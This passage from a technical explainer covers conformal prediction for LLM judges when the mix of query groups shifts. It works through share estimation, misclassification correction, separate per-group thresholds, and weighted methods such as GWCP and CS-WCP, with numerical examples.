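*Items per transfer in Shihab and Afrin's experiments.*

Designing the groups and counting their shares of deployment traffic require no labels. The items used to design the groups are left out of the later steps because clusters fit the items they were built from better than they fit new ones. The test items must be new because the threshold is chosen to cover about 90% of the calibration items, and it does so however deployment traffic changes.

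Shihab and Afrin keep the counting samples separate from the calibration items because their coverage proof requires the estimated shares to be independent of those items. Bhattacharyya and Barber's method doesn't need a separate source count, since it uses the number of calibration items in each group directly.

### Estimating shares from unlabeled traffic

A developer who finds 24 adversarial questions among 120 records would estimate the group's share at 0.20. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of shares that are plausible for this count. For a chosen error probability e, its lower end is the share at which a count of 24 or more would have probability e/2, and its upper end is the share at which a count of 24 or fewer would have probability e/2. If the records are independent, the interval contains the true share with probability at least 1 − e at any sample size.

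Three groups need six intervals, one for each group's source share and one for its deployment share. If each interval could miss the true share with probability 0.05, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 0.30. Shihab and Afrin therefore split a total allowed error probability across the intervals. If the total is 0.05 and the split is equal, each interval gets 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of these six probabilities, so all six intervals contain the true shares with probability at least 95%.

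| Records | Interval for an observed share of 0.2 | Interval for an observed share of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.11 to 0.31 (count of 24) | 0.47 to 0.72 (count of 72) |
| 1,000 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.190 to 0.211 | 0.587 to 0.613 |

*Clopper–Pearson intervals for three groups, with a total error of 0.05 split over six intervals.*

Splitting the budget makes the intervals about a third wider. A single 95% interval for a count of 24 would run from 0.13 to 0.28. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, so a developer needs four times as many records to halve it.

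If the adversarial group has 24 of 120 source records and 72 of 120 deployment records, the estimated share ratio is 3, but given the two intervals, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to more than 6. With 10,000 records in each sample, the range is 2.8 to 3.2. Shihab and Afrin's method, CS-WCP, accounts for this whole range in its prediction sets.

The intervals in their experiments are probably even wider. They adjust the budget for the 336 transfers they test, and if a total error of 0.05 had to cover all of them, a count of 24 would give an interval of 0.08 to 0.38. In their dialogue-summary experiments, they count only 38 records on each side, so even without that adjustment, a count of 8 would give an interval of 0.07 to 0.43.

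Dividing the traffic more finely also makes the intervals less useful. With 20 groups, 40 intervals share the budget, and a group with 6 of 120 records gets an interval from about 1% to 15%. A group with a count of zero may still be present in the traffic. With three groups and 120 records, its share could be as high as 4.5%.

### When labels are the scarce resource

Bhattacharyya and Barber show that estimating the deployment shares from m unlabeled records lowers their method's guaranteed coverage by only 1/(m + 1), which is 0.8 percentage points with 120 records and 0.1 with 1,000. The loss is small despite the wide intervals above because the guarantee averages over all the samples of traffic a developer might have drawn, so shares that are too high in one sample offset shares that are too low in another. The intervals are wide because they are meant to hold for nearly every sample.

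A shortage of labels can lower the guarantee more. The guarantee also falls by the largest value of q/n among the groups, where q is a group's share of deployment traffic and n is its number of labeled calibration items. If adversarial questions make up 0.6 of deployment traffic, this term is 0.6 percentage points with 100 labeled items and 6 points with ten. These are worst-case losses, and Bhattacharyya and Barber expect smaller ones in typical problems.

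The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, also shows the shortage. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring it in a system that measures how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the rules. In the running example, weighting each calibration item by its group's share ratio reduces the 500 items to an effective 242, because the 100 adversarial items have to represent 60% of the traffic. Labeling another 100 adversarial questions would raise the effective size to 429, but counting more traffic would not change it.

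Shihab and Afrin's counting samples are small because the benchmarks are small. A live service can usually count thousands of requests from its logs, so labels will normally be scarcer than requests to count. The exceptions are services with little traffic, the first hours after a launch, and groups that only a person can identify.

### Sampling windows and repeated requests

The intervals account for random sampling error but not for bias from sampling unrepresentative hours or days. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked the topics of 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. In August 2025, programming was more common than games on weekdays but less common on weekends. On desktop computers, the top topic was work and career between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and technology at other times.

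Like the calibration set, the sample should cover whole weeks, and each request should be equally likely to enter it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sampled about 144,000 conversations every day, which works well for comparing days but gives low-traffic days too much weight in an overall share. Suppose code makes up 30% of requests on weekdays and 10% on weekends, and each weekend day has half the traffic of a weekday. Code's share of the week's requests is 26.7%. Equal daily samples would give 24.3%, and a sample from weekdays alone would give 30%.

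The mix of requests can change even when their number stays steady. Zhang and colleagues found no marked daily cycle in the number of requests on a platform with users around the world, but different users may be active at different hours.

Requests also come in bursts. Nixon and colleagues found that when a user sent another request to the same model, it came within 0.1 seconds about half the time and within 10 seconds around 80% of the time. Many of these bursts probably come from software working on a single task. If 10,000 consecutive requests came in runs of ten on the same task, they would contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The interval for a share of 0.2 should then be 0.17 to 0.24, but the formula applied to all 10,000 would give 0.190 to 0.211.

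Drawing requests at random from a full week's log solves this for that week. The next week's shares can still change if a few heavy users leave. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar dependence among 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of 82 scientific papers. It estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. A developer could likewise resample whole users.

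A duplicate should count each time the judge scores it, because coverage is calculated the same way. If the software retries a failed request and the judge scores only the last answer, the earlier attempts should not count. Copies of the same item must not be split between the calibration and test samples.

### Correcting for misassigned items

A classifier that assigns items to the wrong groups biases the shares, and a larger sample does not remove the bias. Suppose a developer knows the true group of every calibration item but has to use a classifier on deployment traffic. A check against human tags gives this confusion matrix:

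| True group | Tagged adversarial | Tagged other |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 70% | 30% |
| Other | 5% | 95% |

If the true share of adversarial questions is 0.6, the classifier correctly tags 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of all questions as adversarial and wrongly tags another 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Using the tagged share of 0.44, the developer would give adversarial questions too little weight and set the threshold too low.

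Let r be the rate at which the classifier recognizes members of the group, and f the rate at which it wrongly tags other items. The tagged share is then r × true share + f × (1 − true share). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation to get the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect tests:

true share = (tagged share − f) / (r − f)

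Here the corrected share is (0.44 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.6. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 other pairs as similar, so the corrected share is (tagged share − 0.032) / 0.840.

False tags matter most for rare groups. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the true share and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of all detections are wrong. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

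With more than two groups, the developer has to solve a system of equations. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) does this for changes in label shares, and the same algebra works for groups. Each entry in its confusion matrix is the fraction of source items with a given true class and a given predicted class. Each class also has a ratio, which is its share of deployment traffic divided by its share of the source data. Multiplying the matrix by these ratios gives the share of deployment traffic that the classifier assigns to each class, so inverting the matrix recovers the ratios. The matrix can't be inverted if, for example, the classifier can't distinguish two of the groups.

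The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by r − f, the classifier's Youden's J. An error in the tagged share becomes about 1.5 times as large when J is 0.65 and ten times as large when J is 0.1. Both r and f are also estimates, and a recognition rate r of 61 out of 70 has a standard error of four percentage points. A Clopper–Pearson interval for the tagged share doesn't account for the magnification or for the uncertainty in r and f, so the developer has to widen it.

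The correction assumes that r and f are the same in the traffic the developer applies it to. Fiedler's results show how much a judge's error rates can differ between two models' answers, and a group classifier's rates could differ too. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate r and f on a random subsample of the traffic they are measuring.

Some developers avoid the correction by using the classifier's tags as the groups in both source and deployment traffic. The tagged shares are then correct by definition, but the mix of questions within each group can change. With the confusion matrix above, adversarial questions make up 7% of the items tagged "other" when they are 20% of all traffic, and 32% when they are 60%. Reweighting the tagged groups would therefore correct only part of the shift.

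## Recalibrating when the groups are observed

A developer who can see which group each item belongs to can restore coverage in two ways. One is to calibrate each group separately, which requires enough labels in every group. The other is to keep a single threshold and weight the calibration items to match the deployment mix, which requires knowing each group's share of deployment traffic. Both methods assume that the distribution of items within each group stays the same.

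### A separate threshold for each group

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues called separate calibration Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known canvases are grids of rectangles. Applied to a judge, it runs as follows:

1. Sort the calibration items into their groups. Let n be the number of items in a group.
2. In each group, take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as that group's threshold. If the rank is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
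3. For a new item, look up its group and keep every label whose score is at or below the group's threshold.

In the running example, the thresholds are the 271st smallest of the 300 scores for short question answering and the 91st smallest of the 100 scores for code and for adversarial factuality. They miss 29, 9 and 9 true labels respectively, compared with 12, 9 and 28 for the common threshold. Coverage is therefore 0.903 for short question answering and 0.91 for each of the other two groups. Overall coverage is 0.906 at the old shares and 0.909 at the new ones, and it stays between 0.903 and 0.91 for any mix of the three groups.

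The same judge output can now lead to different sets in different groups. Suppose the threshold is 0.62 for short question answering and 0.85 for adversarial factuality, and the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.8 of being correct. The label "incorrect" then has a score of 0.8. This is above the threshold for a short question, so the user gets only the label "correct", but below the threshold for an adversarial question, where the user gets both labels.

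### Why the mix of traffic stops mattering

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that each group reaches the nominal level if all the items, including the new one, are exchangeable. A change in the groups' shares breaks that condition. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, need only partial exchangeability, which means that items are exchangeable within each group but not necessarily between groups. Their example is students' exam results, grouped by school.

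With the data from all other groups held fixed, the group's calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, so the usual ranking argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Averaging over the other groups' data does not change this bound.

The argument doesn't depend on how likely a new item is to come from the group. Overall coverage is the sum over the groups of q × c, where q is a group's share of deployment traffic and c is the coverage within that group. If every c is at least 1 − α, overall coverage is too, whatever the shares are. The developer therefore doesn't have to estimate the shares or recalibrate when they change again.

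### What separate thresholds cost

Each group has to supply its own threshold, so the number of labels in the group takes the place of the size of the whole calibration set. At the 90% level, every group therefore needs at least nine labels for a finite threshold. Nine are enough for the guarantee, but the group's coverage then depends heavily on which nine items the developer happened to draw:

| Labels in the group | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
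|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 30 | 28th smallest | 90.3% | 5.2 points | 15% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 300 | 271st smallest | 90.0% | 1.7 points | under 1% |

*Long-run coverage of one group at the 90% level, from the Beta distribution for independent items and scores without ties.*

Applying the guideline of Angelopoulos and Bates, about 1,000 calibration items, to each of three groups would take 3,000 labels.

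Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that the limit of nine applies beyond this procedure, to any fixed rule that uses only the group's own labels and has to be valid for every distribution of scores. Suppose a rule returns a finite threshold after seeing eight low scores. If a ninth item with a score above that threshold is added and the nine are shuffled, the ninth is the new item with probability 1/9, and the rule misses it. The miss rate is then at least 11.1%, above the 10% allowed. The proof does not rule out methods that borrow data from other groups.

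Rounding also has a large effect in small groups. With 18 labels, the threshold is the highest score, and expected coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%. With 19 labels, the threshold is the second-highest score, and expected coverage is 18/20, or 90%. One more label can therefore make the group's sets noticeably smaller. Aldirawi and Guo show that, for scores without ties, no fixed rule that ignores the order of the calibration items can avoid this rounding.

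A small group's overcoverage is easy to misjudge. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), which calibrates survey groups separately, gives a coverage floor of about 0.930 for its smallest group, with 32 calibration items, and 0.903 for its largest, with 355. But these figures come from the formula 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is the upper limit on expected coverage. When there are no ties, expected coverage is 0.909 in the small group and 0.902 in the large one.

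A developer who wants more certainty about a particular group can use a higher rank. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes how to choose the rank using the Beta distribution. To be 90% sure that long-run coverage is at least 90%, a developer with 100 labels would use the 95th smallest score instead of the 91st. With fewer than 22 labels, no finite threshold gives this guarantee.

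The nominal level can also differ between groups, as Fong and Holmes recommend when group sizes vary. At an 80% level, four labels are enough for a finite threshold. If a group at this level has 5% of the traffic and all the others use a 90% level, overall coverage is at least 89.5%. However, overall coverage then depends on the traffic shares again, and it falls if this group's share grows.

### Overlapping groups

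Five tasks and four response policies form either 20 separate groups, one for each combination, or nine overlapping groups, with every item belonging to one task and one response policy. With 150 calibration items, the overlapping groups average 30 items per task and 37.5 per response policy, compared with 7.5 per combination.

Mondrian conformal prediction doesn't allow groups to overlap, but a method from Jung and colleagues (2022) does. It assigns each group a number and sets an item's threshold to the sum of the numbers for the groups the item belongs to. The numbers are fitted by quantile regression so that about 90% of the scores in every group are at or below their thresholds. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) obtains tighter coverage with limited data and drops the assumptions about how the data arise. Its version also works for discrete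 outcomes, such as a judge's labels. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to fractional group membership, which is useful when the groups depend on something the developer can't observe.

Aldirawi and Guo study a simpler option, which is to calibrate each overlapping group separately and keep a label if any of the item's groups would keep it. Extra labels can only raise coverage, so every group keeps its guarantee, but the sets may be larger than necessary. They also calibrate the final sets directly, which gave smaller sets in some of their experiments and larger ones in others.

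Prediction sets that reach their target coverage for every task and every response policy can still fall short when the mix of task and policy combinations changes. Suppose there are two tasks and two policies, and each of the four combinations has a quarter of the traffic. Coverage is 100% when the first policy does the first task or the second policy does the second task, and 80% otherwise, so each task and each policy has 90% coverage. If all traffic moves to the two combinations with 80% coverage, split equally, overall coverage falls to 80%, even though each task and each policy still has half the traffic.

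### Weighting the calibration items

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction (WCP). WCP gives each item a weight w, equal to its probability in deployment traffic divided by its probability in source traffic. If only the group shares change, w is the group's deployment share divided by its source share, q/p. In the running example, w is 1/3 for short question answering, 1 for code and 3 for adversarial factuality.

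WCP computes the conformal p-value of a candidate label from weights instead of counts:

p-value = (w of the new item + sum of w over calibration items with scores at least as large as the label's) / (w of the new item + sum of w over all calibration items)

The procedure keeps the label if this value exceeds α. If all the weights are 1, it is the ordinary conformal p-value. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change it, so only the ratios between the weights need to be correct.

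The new item's weight replaces the "plus one" in the ordinary formula. It has the most effect when the item's group is much more common in deployment than in the calibration set. If the weights of 150 calibration items add up to 150, a new item with a weight above 16.7 makes up more than 10% of the total, so its p-value is above 0.1 for every label and it gets a full set.

The proof that WCP works assumes we know the n + 1 items but not which one is new. If the items are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. After the change in shares, an adversarial question is three times as likely to be the new item as a code item, and nine times as likely as a short question. In general, each item's probability of being the new one is its weight divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. WCP misses the true label only if the new item is among the highest-scoring items whose combined weight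 is at most a fraction α of the total, and this happens with probability at most α.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested WCP on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target. Split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test items that resembled the calibration data. When they drew the test items with a known bias toward certain conditions, its coverage dropped to 82.2%. WCP with the correct weights raised coverage to 90.8%.

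Coverage also varied more between the 5,000 trials. Tibshirani and colleagues found that the effective sample size fully explained this. Coverage varied by about the same amount when they ran the unweighted method on unbiased test items with the calibration set cut to that size. In the running example, the effective size is 242 out of 500, so the standard deviation of coverage should rise from about 1.3 to about 1.9 percentage points.

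### Mixing the groups' score distributions

Bhattacharyya and Barber developed group-weighted conformal prediction (GWCP) for the case where only the group shares change. It uses one threshold for all items:

1. Give each calibration item a weight of q/n, where q is its group's deployment share and n is the number of calibration items in the group.
2. Sort all the scores from smallest to largest and add up their weights in that order.
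3. Take the score at which the sum first reaches 1 − α as the threshold.

The weights within each group add up to that group's deployment share. The threshold is therefore the 1 − α quantile of a mixture of the groups' score distributions, with each group weighted by its deployment share.

In the running example, a short question answering item has a weight of 0.2/300, or about 0.0007, a code item 0.002, and an adversarial question 0.006. At the old threshold, the missed items have a combined weight of 0.194, above the allowed 0.1, so the threshold has to rise. Suppose a higher threshold misses 6 true labels in short question answering, 5 in code and 14 in adversarial factuality. Their combined weight is 0.2 × 6/300 + 0.2 × 5/100 + 0.6 × 14/100 = 0.098. If this threshold is the score of an adversarial question, any lower threshold would also miss that question and raise the total to at least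 0.104, so GWCP uses this threshold.

| | Original threshold | GWCP threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question answering | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.903 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial factuality | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| All, old shares | 0.902 | 0.95 | 0.906 |
| All, new shares | 0.806 | 0.902 | 0.909 |

*Coverage of the calibration items in the running example.*

GWCP restores overall coverage to 0.902, but coverage on adversarial questions is still below 90%. Higher coverage in the other groups makes up for this shortfall. To reach this overall coverage, GWCP gives both labels to some short questions that previously had a clear verdict.

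The new threshold also fits only the new shares, so the developer has to update it whenever the shares change. If traffic returned to the old mix, coverage would be 0.95 and the sets would be larger than necessary. If adversarial questions grew further, to 0.8 of traffic, and each other group made up 0.1, coverage would fall to 0.881.

GWCP leaves out the new item's weight, so its threshold is never higher than WCP's with the same weights. On WCP's scale, the calibration weights in the example add up to 500, and the items missed at the GWCP threshold have a combined weight of 49. For a new code item, WCP adds 1 to both numbers and gets 50/501, or 9.98%, so it uses the same threshold as GWCP. For a new adversarial question, it adds 3 to both and gets 52/503, or 10.3%, so it needs a slightly higher threshold.

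GWCP uses the same threshold for every item, so the developer needs to know only the deployment shares, not the group of each new item. This helps when a service can count its requests by group afterward but can't look up a request's group when the judge scores the answer.

### What happens when the shares are estimates

WCP's guarantee requires the correct weights. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) gives a limit on how much coverage can be lost when the weights are wrong. Lei and Candès used WCP to predict how a treatment would affect an individual patient, where the weights also have to be estimated from data. If the estimated and true weights both average 1 over source traffic, coverage falls by at most half the average absolute difference between them. The developer has to estimate the weights from data other than the calibration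 items.

When the groups' source shares are known, this bound is easy to interpret. Suppose a developer estimates the deployment shares in the running example as 0.25, 0.2 and 0.55, but the true shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The weights for short question answering and adversarial factuality are then 0.417 and 2.75 instead of 0.333 and 3. The average absolute difference is 0.6 × 0.083 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10, and half of it is 0.05, which is exactly the share of traffic that the developer has put in the wrong group.

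Coverage would fall by five points only if the threshold covered every short question and no adversarial ones. At the GWCP threshold, coverage in these groups differs by 0.12, so the coverage identity gives a loss of about 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.6 points. The bound of Lei and Candès is much larger because it must hold for any distribution of scores.

Shihab and Afrin's group plug-in method treats estimated group shares as exact. They count each group's items in separate samples of source and deployment traffic, add half an item to each count, and put the share ratios into the WCP formula. The added half avoids division by zero, but it can largely determine the ratio. If a group has no items among 120 source records and 12 among 120 deployment records, its estimated ratio is 12.5/0.5, or 25. Adding a whole item instead would make the ratio 13. With 150 calibration items, a ratio of 25 would normally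 give every new item from that group a full set.

Bhattacharyya and Barber give a much stronger guarantee for GWCP. The loss in average coverage is at most the expected largest q/n, plus 1/(m + 1) if the shares come from m unlabeled records. In the running example, with 120 unlabeled records, these terms are about 0.006 and 0.008, so average coverage is at least about 88.6%.

With the 120 records in this example, a developer will put about 4.7% of the traffic in the wrong group on average. Lei and Candès's bound therefore allows an average loss of 4.7 points from errors in the deployment shares, compared with 0.8 points for GWCP.

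The gap is even larger with many groups. Bhattacharyya and Barber calculated the older bound for calibration sets of 100 to 1,000 items with equal group shares. When they kept the number of groups at a tenth of the number of items, so that each group had about ten items, the bound did not approach 90% as the data grew. GWCP's guarantee does approach 90%, because q/n shrinks with more groups as well as with more items per group.

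If the developer has a fixed batch of answers to judge, the group proportions in the batch are the deployment shares. The term 1/(m + 1) then disappears, and the guarantee applies to average coverage over that batch.

### The symmetry argument

The proof of GWCP's guarantee relies on the symmetry between a new item and the calibration items in its group. If the new item is an adversarial question, it is exchangeable with the 100 adversarial calibration items, so swapping it with any of them doesn't change the probability of covering it.

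The trade changes one score in the mixed distribution, and that score has a weight of 0.006. The threshold after the trade is therefore at least the 1 − α − 0.006 quantile of the original mixed distribution, so the probability of covering the new question is at least the average probability that an adversarial calibration item scores at or below that quantile.

The same holds for the other groups, with even smaller weights. Averaging over the groups, weighted by their deployment shares, gives the expected weighted fraction of calibration items at or below the lower quantile. By the definition of a quantile, this fraction is at least 1 − α − 0.006.

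### Why the source shares are not needed

This argument takes the number of calibration items in each group as given, so it does not depend on the source shares p or on how the developer chose those numbers. A developer could label 200 adversarial questions and only 50 code items, as long as the labeled items in each group are a random sample of that group.

Weighting each group by its deployment share divided by its number of calibration items can work better than dividing by its source share, even when the source share is known exactly. Suppose the calibration set contains 290 short questions, 100 code items and 110 adversarial questions, while the true source shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With the true share ratios as weights, adversarial questions would get 62.7% of the total weight. With weights of q/n, they get exactly their deployment share of 60%, because each item gets less weight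 when its group has more items than expected.

Bhattacharyya and Barber compared weights computed from the calibration counts, from a separate sample of 100 items and from the true source shares, in a simulation with five groups, 100 calibration items and an 80% target. The separate sample tended to produce undercoverage, but the calibration counts did not. Even the true shares led to slight undercoverage in one of the three settings, because the tested method leaves out the new item's weight.

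This is also the main difference between GWCP and group plug-in. Group plug-in takes its source shares from a separate sample, so GWCP's guarantee does not apply to it. Shihab and Afrin did not run GWCP, and their test results for group plug-in can't show how well it works for judges.

### One tiny group can cause the loss

GWCP's guarantee depends on the largest q/n, so a single group with few labels can weaken it even if all the other groups are large. Bhattacharyya and Barber tested whether this happens in a simulation with between 5 and 50 groups, equal deployment shares and an 80% target. In one version every group had 100 calibration items, in another every group had one, and in a third a single group had one item while all the others had 100.

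Each group's scores fell in its own range, and the group with a single item had scores close to the threshold. With few groups, coverage in the third version was about as low as when every group had only one item. With many groups, coverage was close to 80% in all three versions.

A related example that can be solved exactly shows where the loss comes from. Suppose there are five groups, each with 20% of the traffic. The threshold lies above all the scores in three groups and below all the scores in a fourth, so it has to fall within the scores of the fifth. If that group has only one calibration item, the threshold is that item's score. A new item from the group has an even chance of scoring higher, so GWCP misses half of the group's items on average. It needed to cover all of them to reach 80%, so coverage is 70%, a loss of 10 points. With K groups of equal share and n calibration items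 in the critical group, the loss is 1/(K(n + 1)). It drops to 1.8 points if the group has ten items, and to 1 point if it has one item but there are 50 groups.

This is close to the worst case. If the tiny group's scores had all been far from the threshold, its small size would have made little difference.

Bhattacharyya and Barber also give a corrected version that guarantees the full 1 − α coverage when the deployment shares are known. For an item from a given group, it uses the 1 − α + q/n quantile of the mixed distribution instead of the 1 − α quantile, so the developer needs to know the group of each new item. In the running example, an adversarial question would get the 90.6% quantile, a code item the 90.2% quantile and a short question the 90.07% quantile. If q/n is larger than α for a group, all its items get full sets. This would happen to a group with 60% of the traffic and only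 five labels. When they repeated the simulation with this version, coverage was always at least 80%, though somewhat too high when there were few groups with one item each.

### Groups with no calibration items

A new response policy often has no labeled answers at first. GWCP treats the scores of that policy's answers as infinite, so it sets the threshold as if none of them will be covered. Suppose the new policy writes 5% of the answers. To reach 90% coverage overall, the threshold has to cover 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, of the other answers, so GWCP uses the 94.7% quantile of the other groups' scores. Coverage will be close to 90% or higher even if the judge is always wrong about the new policy's answers.

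Above 10%, GWCP gives every item a full set, and Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that no method can avoid this problem entirely. For numerical labels, any method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length, because the calibration data would look the same whatever the labels in the missing group were.

When each item's group is known, a method can still confine the uninformative sets to the missing group. With separate thresholds, only the new model's answers get full sets. If the new model writes 20% of the answers, the other 80% keep their verdicts, whereas GWCP would give no answer a verdict. A developer can get the same benefit with GWCP by giving the new model's answers full sets and applying GWCP to the rest, with the remaining groups' shares scaled up to add to 1.

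It is risky to leave a group with no calibration items out of the calculation and use the resulting threshold for all items. If 20 groups have equal deployment shares and one has no calibration items, Bhattacharyya and Barber's guarantee falls by 4.5 points, in addition to the usual loss.

### Choosing between the remedies

Separate thresholds are the better choice when there are only a few groups and each has at least about 100 labels. They also suit traffic whose mix changes quickly, for example between weekdays and weekends, because they need no adjustment. Of the two remedies, only separate thresholds protect coverage within each group, which matters if some users ask almost exclusively adversarial or code questions.

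GWCP is preferable when there are many small groups and the developer can count them accurately. If 500 labels are spread evenly over 20 groups with equal deployment shares, separate thresholds must each be set from 25 labels. Rounding then raises expected coverage to 92.3%, making the sets larger than necessary, and coverage within a group has a standard deviation of 5.1 points. With GWCP, the coverage loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.05/25, or 0.2 points, and the threshold uses all 500 labels. However, the developer gives up any guarantee for individual groups and has to keep the shares up to date.

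When group sizes are very uneven, a developer can also combine the two methods by giving each large group its own threshold and applying GWCP to the small groups together. Each small group's share is then its fraction of the small groups' combined traffic. Growth in a large group doesn't affect the guarantee, and the developer has to track only the mix among the small groups.

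## Allowing for error in the estimated shares

With 120 records from each kind of traffic, a developer in the running example might estimate that adversarial questions have become three times as common when the true factor is two or five. Group plug-in uses the estimate in the WCP formula as if it were exact. Shihab and Afrin introduced confidence-set weighted conformal prediction (CS-WCP) in September 2026. It finds the factors consistent with the counts and keeps every label that WCP would keep under at least one combination of those factors.

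### From counts to limits on the share ratios

CS-WCP has four steps:

1. Fix the groups, the nonconformity score, α, and a total error probability δ for the intervals.
2. Count the groups in one unlabeled sample of source traffic and one of deployment traffic, both separate from the calibration set. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every share, splitting δ across the intervals.
3. For each group, divide the lower end of the deployment interval by the upper end of the source interval. This gives L, the lower limit on the group's share ratio. Divide the upper end of the deployment interval by the lower end of the source interval to get the upper limit, U.
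4. For a new item, keep a label if WCP would keep it under some combination of ratios within these limits.

If the observed shares happen to equal the true ones, 120 records in each sample and a δ of 0.05 give these limits:

| Group | True ratio | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question answering | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Code | 1 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial factuality | 3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |

The ranges are wide because each ratio combines the uncertainty of two shares. The limits also don't account for the requirement that shares add up to 1. Shihab and Afrin accept this because it keeps the calculation simple.

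### The endpoint rule

Infinitely many combinations of ratios lie within the limits, but one sum per label is enough to check them all. For a candidate label, let a be the number of a group's calibration scores that are at least as large as the label's, and let b be the group's number of calibration items. In the new item's own group, add 1 to both. If v is the group's share ratio, WCP's p-value is

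p-value = (sum over groups of v × a) / (sum over groups of v × b)

WCP keeps the label if this exceeds α. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and rearranging gives an equivalent condition:

sum over groups of v × h > 0, where h = a − α × b

Each ratio appears in only one term, so the developer can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, using U for groups with a positive h and L for all others. At least one allowed combination keeps the label if and only if this maximum sum is positive. With 20 groups, the developer adds up 20 terms instead of trying more than one million combinations of upper and lower limits.

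If a group never occurs in the source count, the lower end of its source interval is zero and U is infinite. Any label with a positive h in that group then stays in the set. If the group also has fewer than nine calibration items, h is positive for every label at the 90% level, so a new item from the group always gets a full set.

### A worked case

In this example, a label for a new adversarial question has a high score. Four of the 300 calibration scores for short question answering equal or exceed it, as do 4 of the 100 for code and 11 of the 100 for adversarial factuality.

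| Group | h | h × true ratio | h × limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question answering | 4 − 30 = −26 | −8.7 | −4.1 (L = 0.16) |
| Code | 4 − 10 = −6 | −6.0 | −2.2 (L = 0.36) |
| Adversarial factuality | 12 − 10.1 = 1.9 | 5.7 | 12.0 (U = 6.3) |
| Sum | | about −9 | about +5.7 |

With the true ratios, the sum is negative and WCP drops the label, which has a p-value of 8.2%. With the limits, the sum is positive and CS-WCP keeps the label. The highest p-value the limits allow is 10.8%.

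Suppose the lowest of these 19 calibration scores belongs to an adversarial question. A label scoring just above it would have counts of 4, 4 and 10 and a sum of −0.6, so CS-WCP would drop it. The threshold therefore misses 4 short questions, 4 code items and 10 adversarial questions. At the new shares, it covers 92.9% of the calibration items, compared with 90.2% for GWCP.

More counting would remove most of this extra caution. For the same label, larger samples with the same observed shares give:

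| Records in each sample | L, short questions | L, code | U, adversarial | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 6.3 | +5.7 | kept |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 3.8 | −3.8 | dropped |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 3.2 | −7.3 | dropped |

### What the theorem guarantees

Shihab and Afrin prove that CS-WCP's coverage is at least

1 − α − δ − τ − κ

The developer chooses the first two losses. The first, α, is the tolerated fraction of misses, and the second, δ, is the probability that at least one interval misses its true share. The other two losses depend on how the traffic changed, and both are zero if only the groups' shares changed.

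τ measures changes in the items within groups. To calculate it, one would reweight the source items by the true share ratios and compare them with the actual deployment items. τ is the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Suppose half of the code problems in source traffic are hard, but 80% of those in deployment are. The mix within the group has moved by 0.3, and code makes up 0.2 of deployment traffic, so τ is 0.06.

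κ measures changes in the labels of otherwise identical items. It is the total variation distance between the source and deployment label probabilities for an item, averaged over deployment traffic. If stricter unit tests reverse the label of 5% of code answers, κ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. With α at 0.10 and δ at 0.05, the guarantee in this example is 78%.

The proof has four steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its true share, so the true ratios lie within the limits.
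2. The CS-WCP set then contains every label that WCP would keep with the true ratios. WCP would cover at least 1 − α of new items if deployment traffic were simply source traffic with different group shares.
3. Actual deployment traffic differs from this reweighted traffic by at most τ + κ in the probability of any event, including a miss.
4. If an interval fails, the proof assumes that the set misses the label.

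Running CS-WCP at α = 0.10 therefore guarantees less than 90% coverage, even when only the shares have changed. With δ at 0.05, the guarantee is 85%. A developer who wants 90% could set α to 0.09 and δ to 0.01, which makes the intervals about a fifth wider.

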